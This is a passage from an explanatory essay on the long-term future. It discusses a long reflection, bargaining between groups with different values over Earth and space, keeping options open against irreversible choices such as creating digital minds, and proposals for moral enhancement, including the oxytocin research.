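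The reflection could still be useful if people never agreed, because it could expose mistakes that nobody would defend. A harder problem is keeping everyone from acting in the meantime. A group that settled space or redesigned its children during the reflection could decide the outcome for everyone else, so someone would have to stop it. People would also keep dying while they waited, unless safe treatments for ageing came first. These would make a long reflection much easier to accept, but they would also keep alive the people whose opinions most needed to change.

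### Compromise and keeping options open

People who never agree can still gain from a bargain. Suppose one group mainly wants to keep Earth human and assigns 90 of its 100 points to Earth and 10 to everything beyond it. A second group wants posthumans to fill the galaxy and assigns 1 point to Earth and 99 to the rest of space. If each group controls half of Earth and half of space, both score about 50. If the first group gets Earth and the second gets the rest, they score 90 and 99.

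Forethought regards partial agreement combined with trade as the most likely route to a mostly-great future, under the right conditions. Several things could go wrong. If the first group considers posthumans an abomination wherever they live, living apart from them won't satisfy it. Someone could also threaten to create suffering to get a better deal. Animals, unborn people and digital minds designed never to complain have nothing to bargain with, so they depend on others to speak for them. Above all, a ruler who already controls everything has no need to compromise, so the groups have to strike a bargain before power becomes too concentrated.

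Reversible steps can help people who distrust both reflection and bargaining. MacAskill observes that we can preserve something and later decide it wasn't worth keeping, but we can't get back what we have destroyed. This gives even a successionist a strong reason to prefer coexistence. Someone who is 99% sure that machines are better than we are could keep humanity while giving up very little, and would avoid an irreversible mistake if they were wrong.

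The same reasoning supports caution about creating posthumans. MacAskill recommends explicitly temporary commitments because a government can repeal a law or let it expire. But once there are a billion digital people with rights, nobody can undo their creation without killing them. Keeping options open therefore means preventing human extinction while also not filling the world quickly with new kinds of mind.

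### Moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu think better institutions alone won't protect the future, because people are too partial to themselves, their families and the near term. MacAskill admits that he took a long time to accept longtermism. Persson and Savulescu argue that less motivated people are therefore unlikely to adopt it worldwide, and that it can't become locked in unless they do. They conclude that protecting the future also requires moral enhancement, including by biological methods if these are safe and effective, and perhaps cognitive enhancement so that people can foresee the results of their actions.

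Partiality does make global problems harder to solve, but partial people would have to choose the proposed remedy. Parents who won't make small sacrifices for distant strangers may not want a drug that makes them care less about favouring their own children. Many would also deny that this was an improvement, since special love for particular people is a large part of what they value.

Nobody has a treatment that reliably does what Persson and Savulescu want. Some writers hoped that oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, would make people kinder. But in 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that it made Dutch men favour other Dutch men over outsiders. Later researchers have struggled to reproduce many of the hormone's reported effects, both good and bad.

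A better treatment would still have to reach almost everyone to prevent deliberate catastrophes. If 99.9% of eight billion people took it, eight million would not, and a few of those could be enough to release an engineered disease. Compulsory treatment would come closer to full coverage, but it would let one authority decide what counts as moral and build its answer into everyone's mind. A government could call obedience a virtue, and the treatment would make its citizens sincerely agree. Voluntary treatments that wear off would carry much less of this risk, because people could stop taking them and judge the results with their old values.
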